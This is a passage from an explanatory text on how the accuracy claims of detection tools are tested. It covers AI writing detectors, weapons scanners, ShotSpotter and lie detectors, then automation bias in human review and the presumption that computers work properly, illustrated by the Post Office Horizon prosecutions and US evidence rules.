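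The college usually doesn't know how many of its students use AI, and it can't infer this from the number of flags alone. With a false positive rate of 5.85 percent instead of 5, the detector would flag 585 essays even if students had written all 10,000 themselves.

Sellers may also report that a detector made no false accusations in testing. The strength of this evidence depends on how many human-written texts the test included. If the true false positive rate is 1 percent, the chance of getting through 300 human essays without a mistake is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A clean record on 300 essays is thus compatible with a rate of about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. By the rule of three, the upper limit after a test with no mistakes is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 human essays without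 a mistake. The difference matters to a college that marks 100,000 essays a year, because a 1 percent rate could mean nearly 1,000 false accusations.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) tested detectors for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that a developer can build into a language model's output. Two of the detectors made no false positives on 237 texts without a watermark. Tamim and Khan calculated that the true rate could still be as high as 1.6 percent, using a slightly more cautious formula than the rule of three. A third detector wrongly flagged 10 of 184 texts, or 5.4 percent. The two detectors with no false positives also missed 21 and 25 of the 30 watermarked texts, before anyone had tried to remove the watermark. A detector that rarely flags anything will produce few false positives, so the false positive rate means little unless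 the seller also reports the sensitivity, the share of watermarked texts that the detector catches.

### Setting the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold that triggers an alarm, much as a polygraph examiner sets a pass mark. The seller can measure sensitivity at a low threshold and false alarms at a high one, then advertise both figures even though no customer could get both at the same threshold.

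Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners meant to distinguish weapons from harmless objects, so that people don't have to empty their pockets. According to the FTC, more than 800 American schools had them by late 2024. The agency accused Evolv of making false or unsupported claims, including that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through a scanner. School officials then raised the sensitivity, which led to what the FTC called a "50% false alarm rate". This could mean that half of the alarms were false or that half of all scans set off a false alarm. In 2023 Evolv introduced another setting to catch more knives, but warned that it would still miss some, false alarms would increase and schools might need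 extra staff.

For *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman obtained records from the school district in Dorchester County, Maryland. Over seven months, scanners there flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans, and staff confirmed 123 weapons. About 1 alarm in 270 was for a weapon, and roughly 23 percent of scans of people without weapons set off an alarm. Nobody can calculate the scanners' sensitivity from these records, because staff had no reason to search people who didn't set off an alarm.

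A scanner with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. Checking a bag takes seconds, and finding 123 weapons may be worth a lot of inconvenience. An ordinary metal detector might have stopped more people than the scanner did. The school needs to know how many weapons each machine would miss, how many people each would stop, and how much each would cost, measured at the setting it will use.

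School staff see every false alarm, because they open the bag and find a laptop, but they may never learn about a knife that gets through. This gives buyers more incentive to reduce false alarms than missed weapons. In November 2026 a Pennsylvania high school switched off a different AI weapons detector that kept mistaking everyday items for guns, as TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports. A system that rarely raised an alarm and missed most weapons might have caused fewer complaints.

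The number of weapons found doesn't by itself show how well a scanner works either, because both a high count and a low one can be taken as success. A California school safety director told Cera and Koppelman that he had confiscated several guns on his first day with Evolv. In a Virginia district, the number of weapons found other than guns fell by 72 percent from the previous year, and a school board member saw this as a sign that the investment was paying off. Both may be real successes, but the Virginia count could have fallen either because students left their weapons at home or because the scanners missed them.

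### Deciding what counts as an error

Sellers can also raise an accuracy figure by defining errors narrowly. Workado boasted on its website that its detector was so good that it would even flag human writing if it sounded robotic. A student falsely accused of using AI would call that a mistake.

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that alerts police to suspected gunfire. Its maker, now called SoundThinking, advertised 97 percent accuracy for 2019 to 2021 and paid a consulting firm, Edgeworth Economics, to review the calculation. The company relied on police departments to report mistakes, and an alert that nobody challenged counted as correct. But officers who find an empty street often cannot tell whether someone fired a gun and left or the microphones picked up a firework, so they have little reason to report an error.

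In 2021, Chicago's inspector general instead measured how often police found evidence of a gun crime after an alert. Officers had recorded an outcome for 50,176 alerts over 17 months, and they found such evidence in about 9 percent of them. New York City's comptroller later found that police had confirmed shootings after 8 to 20 percent of alerts in the months it sampled. SoundThinking replied that a lack of evidence doesn't mean there was no gunfire. The objection is fair, since a revolver leaves no shell casings and witnesses may not want to talk to the police.

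Neither 97 percent nor 9 percent measures how often the alerts were right. The company counted unresolved alerts as successes, while anyone who treats the inspector general's figure as an accuracy rate counts them all as failures. Independent testers could fire guns at known times and places to measure how many shots the system detects, and set off fireworks and record other loud noises to see how many it mistakes for gunfire. To estimate how many alerts are genuine in a particular city, they would also need to know how common each sound is there.

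Chicago stopped using the system in 2024, while New York renewed its contract. The two cities could reasonably disagree about whether the chance of reaching a wounded person sooner justified sending officers to empty streets. But in 2017, a company analyst had testified in a San Francisco criminal case that the sales and marketing department, not the engineers, had come up with an earlier accuracy guarantee.

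Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarises patients' records for hospital staff, advertised that its summaries contained fewer than one "severe hallucination" (a serious invented statement) per 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such figure in its marketing, or to have an independent auditor support it. The company denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its error rate accurately.

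By the rule of three, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. They would also have to compare each summary with the patient's record, because a false sentence about an allergy can look normal. And they would need to agree on what "severe" means, because a reviewer who counts only errors that harmed a patient may report a very different rate from one who reads the same summaries and counts any error that could have.

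### Who ran the test

Evolv told customers that the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security had tested its scanner as a "fully independent third party", a claim the FTC disputed in its complaint. The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises allegations that Evolv helped the centre design the experiment, worked with it to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences.

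A manufacturer's involvement in a test becomes a problem when it can choose the objects that go through the scanner or remove failures from the report. Helping with the test or paying for it isn't proof of bias, since the manufacturer sometimes has to set the machine up correctly and few laboratories work for nothing. Readers should look for the same kinds of influence in journalism. Cera and Koppelman's largely favourable article about Evolv discloses that an investment fund affiliated with its publisher held shares in the company.

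Evolv disagreed with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company says the case concerned past marketing and did not challenge the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. It also says it has always encouraged customers to test the scanner themselves.

The face recognition industry has a better arrangement. Companies can submit their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on its own images and publishes the error rates. IntelliVision did so, which let the FTC compare the results with the company's claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. According to Faegre Drinker, IntelliVision was not among the top 100 algorithms as of December 2023. The ranking was the right evidence because the company had claimed a high position, though even the hundredth-best algorithm may be very accurate.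 IntelliVision settled, and the FTC made its order final in January 2025.

Sellers of new lie detectors face a harder problem, because outsiders rarely have enough cases in which they know who lied. Converus says that EyeDetect+, which combines eye movements with polygraph measurements, is about 90 percent accurate. According to The Intercept, a member of the company's advisory board said in 2020 that he did not use its EyeDetect system because the database was small and came mostly from one laboratory. Converus replied to broader doubts by citing a study of more than 300 people that found no significant difference between eye movements in the laboratory and in the field. The study is relevant, but similar eye movements don't establish that the test catches liars equally well in both settings. Converus acknowledged that it had not tested EyeDetect for every use. Its case studies include marriage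 counselling, where neither the counsellor nor the company is likely to learn who told the truth.

Outside researchers have tested voice analysis more directly. The maker of the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer, a widely sold program, has advertised accuracy above 95 percent. Researchers funded by the US Justice Department's research institute tested it and a competing program on 319 people recently arrested in Oklahoma. They asked each person about recent drug use and checked the answers with urine tests. On average, the programs caught about 15 percent of those who lied and wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of those who told the truth. People who knew about the voice test seemed to lie less often, so a police department could find the program useful for the same reason agencies like the polygraph.

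Defenders of voice analysis argue that it works only when the stakes are high, and the arrestees had little to lose by lying to researchers. That might explain some of the missed lies. If so, the seller should test it in high-stakes cases where the truth is independently known, instead of advertising an accuracy figure that depends on confessions.

### Why buyers seldom check

Some sellers treat their software, training data and test results as trade secrets. They may have good reasons, since a competitor could copy a model and someone planning an attack could study which knives a scanner misses. But outsiders can count mistakes without seeing the code, as in the black-box studies that PCAST wanted for forensic examiners. NIST's face recognition tests let companies keep their methods secret while publishing how often they fail. (A criminal defendant may have a stronger reason to ask for the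 source code, because a program that usually works can still have mishandled his case.)

Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance results without the seller's permission. Lawyers call these DeWitt clauses, after the computer scientist David DeWitt, whose comparison of databases in the 1980s displeased Oracle. A buyer bound by such a clause may run its own tests but cannot warn other buyers about what it finds, so each new customer has to start from the seller's own claims.

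Many buyers also lack the skills to test what they buy. A school district may employ nobody who can design a trial or calculate an error rate, and may assume that the seller has done this work. Workado had relied on a student project. Some schools do test their scanners. The California safety director had police officers walk through Evolv's machine with "every weapon imaginable", and told Cera and Koppelman that it worked, though small knives could get through at lower settings. This was a useful check of sensitivity, but only for the weapons and settings the officers tried, and it could not measure how many students would trigger false alarms on a normal morning.

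By the time problems emerge, a buyer may have trained its staff and signed a multiyear contract. The FTC required Evolv to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. SecurityInfoWatch reported that this option covered only about 4 percent of Evolv's installed scanners and excluded schools that had first run a pilot for at least 30 days. Several school systems said publicly that they would keep the machines. Dorchester County wrote in one email that "Doing nothing was NOT an option", which is a reason to buy something but doesn't settle whether to buy this scanner or an ordinary metal detector.

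The settlements changed what companies could advertise but didn't require customers to reassess tools they had already bought. Evolv reached a $15 million settlement with investors who said it had overstated the scanner's effectiveness, and they sought a court's initial approval in April 2026, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*. The company still added 70 customers in the second quarter of that year, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

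Federal enforcement may also become less strict. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. This was its first action under a White House plan that required it to review all its final orders, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The Rytr case did not involve an accuracy claim, though, and the agency said it would still pursue companies that deceive customers about what their generative AI can do.

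### What an adequate validation report contains

The FTC's order against IntelliVision requires the company to base its claims on tests that qualified people have conducted objectively. It must record the dates, results and methods of those tests, along with the number and sources of the images and people, according to the FTC and Faegre Drinker. The order also requires testing methods that experts in the profession generally accept. This requirement resembles the old *Frye* rule and has the same weakness if the relevant experts all sell or practise the method.

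A buyer deciding whether to act on a tool's results would need a report that includes:

- the exact software version, settings and threshold, with the date of the test
- how the testers chose the cases, how closely these resemble the buyer's own, and how anyone knew the correct answers
- a definition of each kind of error, and a full table of results that includes inconclusive answers, technical failures and excluded cases
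- the sensitivity and false positive rate, with the range of uncertainty around each, and separate results for groups or conditions in which performance may differ
- the positive predictive value at several plausible base rates
- who designed, ran and paid for the test, who could edit the report, and whether outsiders can repeat it

Even a good accuracy report goes out of date. A text detector tested on one generation of language models may miss text written by the next, and a software update can change the false positive rate of a product still sold under the same name. The seller should repeat the test after a significant change, and the buyer should check a sample of its own cases.

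A college could do part of that check fairly easily. Essays submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 almost certainly contain none of its writing. If the college still has 3,000 of them and may lawfully use them, it can count how many the detector flags. Staff can then generate essays with current AI models, edit some of them as a student might, and count how many the detector misses. The results would still be uncertain, because the old essays may differ from today's assignments and nobody knows exactly how students disguise AI writing. But the college would have its own estimates of both error rates before accusing anyone.

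## Whether a human reviewer corrects the error

A college that knows how often its detector is wrong may still use it, reasoning that a teacher makes the final decision. Courts and agencies often give the same answer when someone doubts a forensic match or a risk score. The strength of that answer depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches and how many the reviewer adds. After the Madrid bombings, several more fingerprint examiners checked the mistaken match to Brandon Mayfield and confirmed it.

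### What review has to achieve

Suppose a detector is right about 900 of 1,000 essays. A teacher reviews every result and overturns half of the 100 wrong ones, but also a tenth of the 900 right ones. She corrects 50 mistakes and makes 90 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90 to 86 percent.

More generally, let *a* be the share of yes-or-no answers the system gets right. If the reviewer overturns a share *c* of its wrong answers and a share *h* of its right ones, the final accuracy is *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. Review raises accuracy only if *c*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the system is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At 99 percent, the threshold is 99 times, so a more accurate system is harder for a reviewer to improve.

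This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. A college may consider a false accusation much worse than a missed case of cheating. A teacher who reviews only flagged essays and clears some of them will reduce false accusations, even if overall accuracy falls.

### What the examiner already knows

Contextual bias occurs when what an examiner knows about a case changes how they read the evidence. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports a test for this bias among five working fingerprint examiners, all volunteers, with an average of 17 years' experience. For each examiner, the researchers found a crime-scene print and a suspect's print that the same examiner had declared a match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

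The volunteers had agreed to be tested at some point within a year, without knowing when. A colleague then gave each of them the old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. They were told to ignore this background and judge only the prints, and they had no time limit. One examiner again declared a match, three said the prints definitely did not match, and the fifth said there was too little information to decide.

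Five people is a very small sample, and the story was about as suggestive as it could be. The study also had no comparison group of examiners who saw their old prints again without the story. Some of the changes may therefore have been ordinary inconsistency, like that of the hair examiners who classified the same hair differently on different days. But three complete reversals out of five are hard to explain that way.

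A computer's output can influence an examiner too. In a later experiment, researchers put 3,680 computer-generated lists of candidate prints into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied where the true match appeared. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, where the software normally puts its best candidates.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three mock criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third.

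In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66 percent of those who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37 percent of those who had already seen it. Few people adopted the wrong rating. When they had to confirm or change it, 25 of the 150 endorsed it, 58 gave the right answer, and 67 chose a medium probability of guilt, so the bad advice mostly made people doubt clear evidence. Good advice helped in the two earlier cases. Of those who saw it first, 63 percent got both cases right, compared with 35 percent of those who judged first.

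Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

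Automation bias is harder to detect in official records. Officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. They disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, so human review changes very few of its assessments. Yet Agudo and colleagues point out that only 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials defer too much, because they would also seldom disagree with an excellent system, and 18 percent may be well above the average prisoner's risk.

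### Accusing someone with a machine's help

People are usually reluctant to call someone a liar. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a machine would change that. The researchers collected 1,536 statements about weekend plans, half of them false, and trained an algorithm to identify the false ones. It was right 67 percent of the time, catching 81 percent of the lies but also flagging 47 percent of the true statements.

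The researchers then asked 2,040 other people to read one statement each and decide whether it was a lie. These judges knew that half the statements were false. They earned 50 pence for a correct answer, and an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Judges without the algorithm accused the writer only 19 percent of the time, and their judgments were no better than chance.

When judges could buy the algorithm's prediction for 5 pence, 31 percent did so, and these buyers made accusations 58 percent of the time. People who wanted the prediction might have been more likely to make accusations anyway. To check, the researchers let another group ask for the prediction, then told those who did that it was unavailable. They made accusations 28 percent of the time, so the best estimate is that the prediction raised the rate from 28 to 58 percent.

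The algorithm called 64 percent of the statements lies, and buyers nearly always accepted its judgments. Of the statements it called lies, 63 percent were actually lies, but that share would fall to 16 percent if only one statement in ten were a lie.

One possible reason for the extra accusations is that a machine lets people shift responsibility for them. But people were also more likely to buy the prediction if they thought, correctly in this case, that the algorithm was better than they were.

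### Overruling a better system

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, a reluctance to use or follow an algorithm that is more accurate than the person. Most judges in the lie-detection experiment declined to buy the prediction. A separate group of 510 received it free, without asking, and their accuracy was 56 percent, ten percentage points above that of people with no algorithm and ten below that of the algorithm alone. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that von Schenk and colleagues published.

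| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed | 205 | 86 | 291 |
| Judge disagreed | 136 | 83 | 219 |
| Total | 341 | 169 | 510 |

The judges corrected 83 mistakes and made 136 new ones. They rejected 49 percent of the wrong predictions and 40 percent of the right ones, a ratio of about 1.2. To improve on this algorithm, they would have needed a ratio of more than 2.

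The judges accepted 87 percent of the predictions that a statement was true, but only 40 percent of the predictions that it was a lie. Someone who thinks a false accusation is much worse than a missed lie could reasonably refuse to make an accusation when the chance of a lie is 63 percent, although these judges earned money only for being right.

Experts may be especially prone to algorithm aversion. *Medical Economics* reports that about three-quarters of studies of it have found the effect, and that it is strongest among highly trained people. In law, it can be hard to tell whether the model or the judge is wrong. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which leading language models tended to follow the law, while professional judges were more open to nonlegal considerations. Whether a judge who overruled such a model would be correcting an error depends on how strictly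 judges should follow precedent.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments require a person to oversee their algorithms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and argued that such rules can do more harm than good. The rules let an agency use an algorithm that people distrust, provided that a human has some say in the decision. In his view, this makes sense only if the human can remove the errors and biases that caused the distrust.

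Green's next premise is that people cannot do this reliably. An official who approves everything satisfies a rule against "solely" automated decisions. Officials with real discretion may defer too much, or disagree in the wrong cases. In several American jurisdictions, judges often detained defendants whom a risk tool had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning can make people trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong.

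The evidence on detention is less conclusive than it looks, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have fled or reoffended if released. The racial disparity in how people with the same score are treated is harder to defend.

The third premise is that an oversight rule makes a faulty tool acceptable without making it any better. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The court required warnings about the program's weaknesses and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that never changes one is useless.

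Finally, he argues that oversight moves the blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a face-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators.

Green concludes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then win public approval. If officials wouldn't trust a tool without a reviewer, they should improve it or stop using it.

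The premise about legitimacy is the least certain. Green cites officials who defend a tool by pointing to human oversight, but the Wisconsin court might have allowed COMPAS anyway, with fewer warnings. A reviewer whose changes make an algorithm's results less accurate may still do better with the algorithm than without it, as the people who received free lie-detection advice did. An agency whose staff now decide unaided could reasonably accept that improvement. Green's proposal would allow this if the agency has tested its staff and the algorithm together.

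### Would better training and design help?

Defenders of human oversight can argue that much of the evidence comes from badly designed review. Green calls this an open question, though he doubts that training and design can fully fix the problem. One promising idea is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. In the Spanish experiment, 66 percent of those who judged first were right in the case with bad advice, but only 43 percent still gave the right answer after seeing the advice. Of those who saw the advice first, 34 percent were right, and the difference between 43 and 34 percent could easily be chance. An agency that tries this method should therefore preserve the first judgment, perhaps by sending disagreements to another reviewer.

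A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the doctors in each group consulted the AI. The group with planted errors scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the other group. Since half of the first group's recommendations were sound, the gap was probably larger in the three cases with errors. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without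 it.

Untrained people did poorly at catching a chatbot's errors in experiments that Shaw and Nave (2026) describe in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants solved puzzles that tempt people towards a wrong first answer, and some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly programmed to be either correct or confidently wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that accuracy fell to about 31 percent when the chatbot was wrong, and that access to it made people more confident. Participants who enjoy thinking hard rejected its mistakes more often.

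Fluent answers also give reviewers misleading signs of quality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people took a confident style or citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced programmers supervising AI agents assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, which is risky if the tests missed the problem.

The largest experiment with officials is more encouraging. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received an AI assistant, JudgeGPT, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it far more, and they used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to check.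 In a district with a typical share of these judges, courts resolved an estimated 6.3 percent more cases a year, and the appeal rate did not rise.

This suggests that officials can learn which tasks to give an AI, and that may be easier than learning to spot its errors. But appeals measure those errors only indirectly, because a litigant may not notice a mistake or may be unable to afford a challenge. Reversals by higher courts will take years to appear.

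### When review adds accuracy

Reviewers are most useful when they have information the system lacked. A school guard who opens a bag after a scanner's alarm can see whether it contains a knife. A teacher who only rereads a flagged essay learns much less than one who also looks at earlier drafts and talks to the student. A second fingerprint examiner also adds more if he doesn't know what the first one decided.

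Reviewers also need time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that requiring a person to approve every decision leads to rubber-stamping when the volume is high. An official who reviews 500 outputs in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. An agency might catch more mistakes by checking a sample thoroughly, but this would protect only the people in the sample unless the agency also corrected the system.

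Reviewers must be free in practice to disagree with the algorithm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use an algorithm to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Green cites an evaluation that found they had overridden many of its errors. The county asks staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. That may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreement easier for a busy employee. Requiring a short reason for agreement as well would reduce the difference in effort.

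Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong, which hair examiners almost never did. PCAST proposed mixing test cases into routine work, and the agency could do the same for reviewers by deliberately making the system's output wrong in some of the test cases. The agency could then tell reviewers how they did and count how often they overturned wrong outputs and right ones. If those counts show that review makes decisions less accurate, the agency should not cite review as a safeguard against the system's mistakes.

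## How courts treat the output of machines

Judges and jurors can seldom look inside the computer that produced a record, so a case may depend on who has to prove that the computer worked. In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that it did unless there is evidence to the contrary. David Allen Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that if a post office's computer showed a shortfall, a court could accept that money was missing unless the defendant, who ran the post office, showed that the computer was not working correctly.

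### The presumption that a computer was working

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer's record in English courts to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that section 69 "serves no useful purpose". Parliament repealed it in 1999, and since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless the other side produces evidence that it wasn't.

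In a 2020 report described by the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, nine experts led by the barrister Paul Marshall argued that the commission had misunderstood how computers fail. A program can run smoothly for years and give a wrong figure only when an unusual sequence of events triggers a hidden fault. The commission had assumed that errors either come from wrong data or are obvious at once because the machine crashes.

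Suppose an accounting system serves 12,000 branches, and each month it wrongly reports a shortfall in one branch in 1,000. That adds up to 144 false shortfalls a year, although 99.9 percent of monthly accounts have none and most people would say the system works. If real thefts cause another 144, half of the reported shortfalls are false, and knowing that the system generally works doesn't help a court tell which ones.

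As the commission said, section 69 achieved little because it was easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's computerised tills had been working, and held that she did not need to be a computer expert to give it.

### The Horizon prosecutions

In 1999, the Post Office began widely installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches as independent contractors, had to make their branch's cash match Horizon's figures. If the cash was short, the Post Office demanded the difference, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of these cases.

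Courts presumed that Horizon was working unless a sub-postmaster produced some evidence of a fault. If she did, the prosecution had to prove that the system had been working, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have revealed a fault. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the difficulty of rebutting the presumption close to oppressive, especially in private prosecutions. In most Horizon cases, the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

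Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for more of those records before her trial in 2010. Judges refused to stop the case over the missing material, and a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. Fujitsu and Post Office staff had recently discussed a bug that made branch accounts differ from the central ones, but nobody told the defence. The jury convicted her of stealing about £75,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. A Post Office lawyer then wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would deter other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". The verdict set no legal precedent, but the Post Office could now cite it to anyone who doubted the system.

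Many defendants pleaded guilty and never had a trial. Horizon showed a shortfall of about £36,000 at Jo Hamilton's village shop in Hampshire, and she pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. The Post Office's lawyers had refused in advance to accept a plea that blamed the computer. Guilty pleas like hers seemed to confirm that Horizon was right, much as a confession seems to confirm a polygraph chart. The Post Office also told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble, which made it harder for them to recognise a pattern.

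The pattern emerged when the sub-postmasters found each other. In 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly reported the cases of seven of them, and a group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates eventually sued the Post Office. Through the lawsuit, their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors and evidence that its staff could change a branch's records from another location. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust.

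The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Hamilton's and Misra's. It found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon and had failed in its duties to investigate and disclose them. A television drama drew national attention to the scandal in January 2024, and that May Parliament passed an Act quashing most of the remaining convictions. The Act did not cover cases brought by the government's benefits department. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) put the number of these cases at about 100 and reported that reviews of them were still delayed in July 2026.

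The presumption was only one cause of these convictions. The Post Office also broke its legal duty to disclose material that helped the defence. Even under section 69, it could have called a Fujitsu employee to say that Horizon was working, as it did at Misra's trial anyway. But because of the presumption, the prosecution did not have to prove anything about Horizon as long as the error records stayed hidden. The Post Office also had an interest in the rule. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* reports that the Post Office had written to the Law Commission in 1995, when the commission was consulting on a change.

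### A review without a result

Marshall's group proposed that prosecutors disclose a system's known errors and the records of changes to it. If these revealed shortcomings, prosecutors would have to prove that none could have affected the evidence. The Law Gazette found no sign that the government had acted on the proposal. The Justice Gap's *‘Swift review’ needed of computer evidence* reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, also called for a change in the law.

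In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, accounting systems like Horizon and programs that detect fraud or plagiarism. It wanted to leave out text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of what a phone contains. Submissions closed on April 15, 2025. In September 2026 the government was still promising on its website to summarise the responses "in due course", and the presumption remained in force.

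The government's main worry is that courts would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, since computer records appear in a huge number of prosecutions, including routine driving cases. Marshall's proposal would largely avoid this delay, because it starts with disclosing records that a well-run system should already keep. Hamilton told Computer Weekly that the accused should not have to prove that the computer wasn't working.

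Restoring section 69 would not be enough for AI. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, by a group of academics, argues that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date for systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face recognition program that wrongly matches one stranger in 1,000 is working normally when it makes that mistake. A court would need to know the false positive rate, which a certificate that the computer was working would not contain.

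### Authentication and hearsay in American courts

The US Federal Rules of Evidence contain no presumption like the English one, but a machine's output can still reach a jury without much scrutiny. The party offering the output must first authenticate it by showing that it is what the party says it is. The standard is low, since the judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the output authentic. One way to meet it, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to offer evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result".

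This wording appears in a rule about authenticity, though it sounds like a test of accuracy. Suppose a delivery company offers a GPS log to show where its van was. A manager can describe how the tracker works and say that it has been accurate, and a judge may accept this without asking for an error rate. Another rule, 902(13), may allow the company to authenticate the log with a written certificate instead of a witness.

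An essay in the Texas Law Review, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, found only 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule. In 12 of them, the court found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two. In 13 cases, the court mentioned an alternative, testimony from a witness with knowledge of the item, which does not require proof that the machine is accurate. A few judges have examined reliability more closely. One federal court in New York declined to approve spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance because the government's certificate did nothing to establish that the information was reliable. These opinions are probably a small share of the cases involving machine evidence, since many judges admit it without writing an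 opinion and many opponents never object.

The rule against hearsay rarely excludes machine output either. A witness generally cannot repeat what someone else said outside court to prove that it is true, because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who said it. But the federal rules define hearsay as a statement by a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the country said that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. The prosecution showed a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates of the arrest. The appeals court held that a marker the program placed automatically was not hearsay, although one that a person had placed and labelled would be. It said that any doubts about the program should be dealt with under the rules on authentication.

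### Access to the source code

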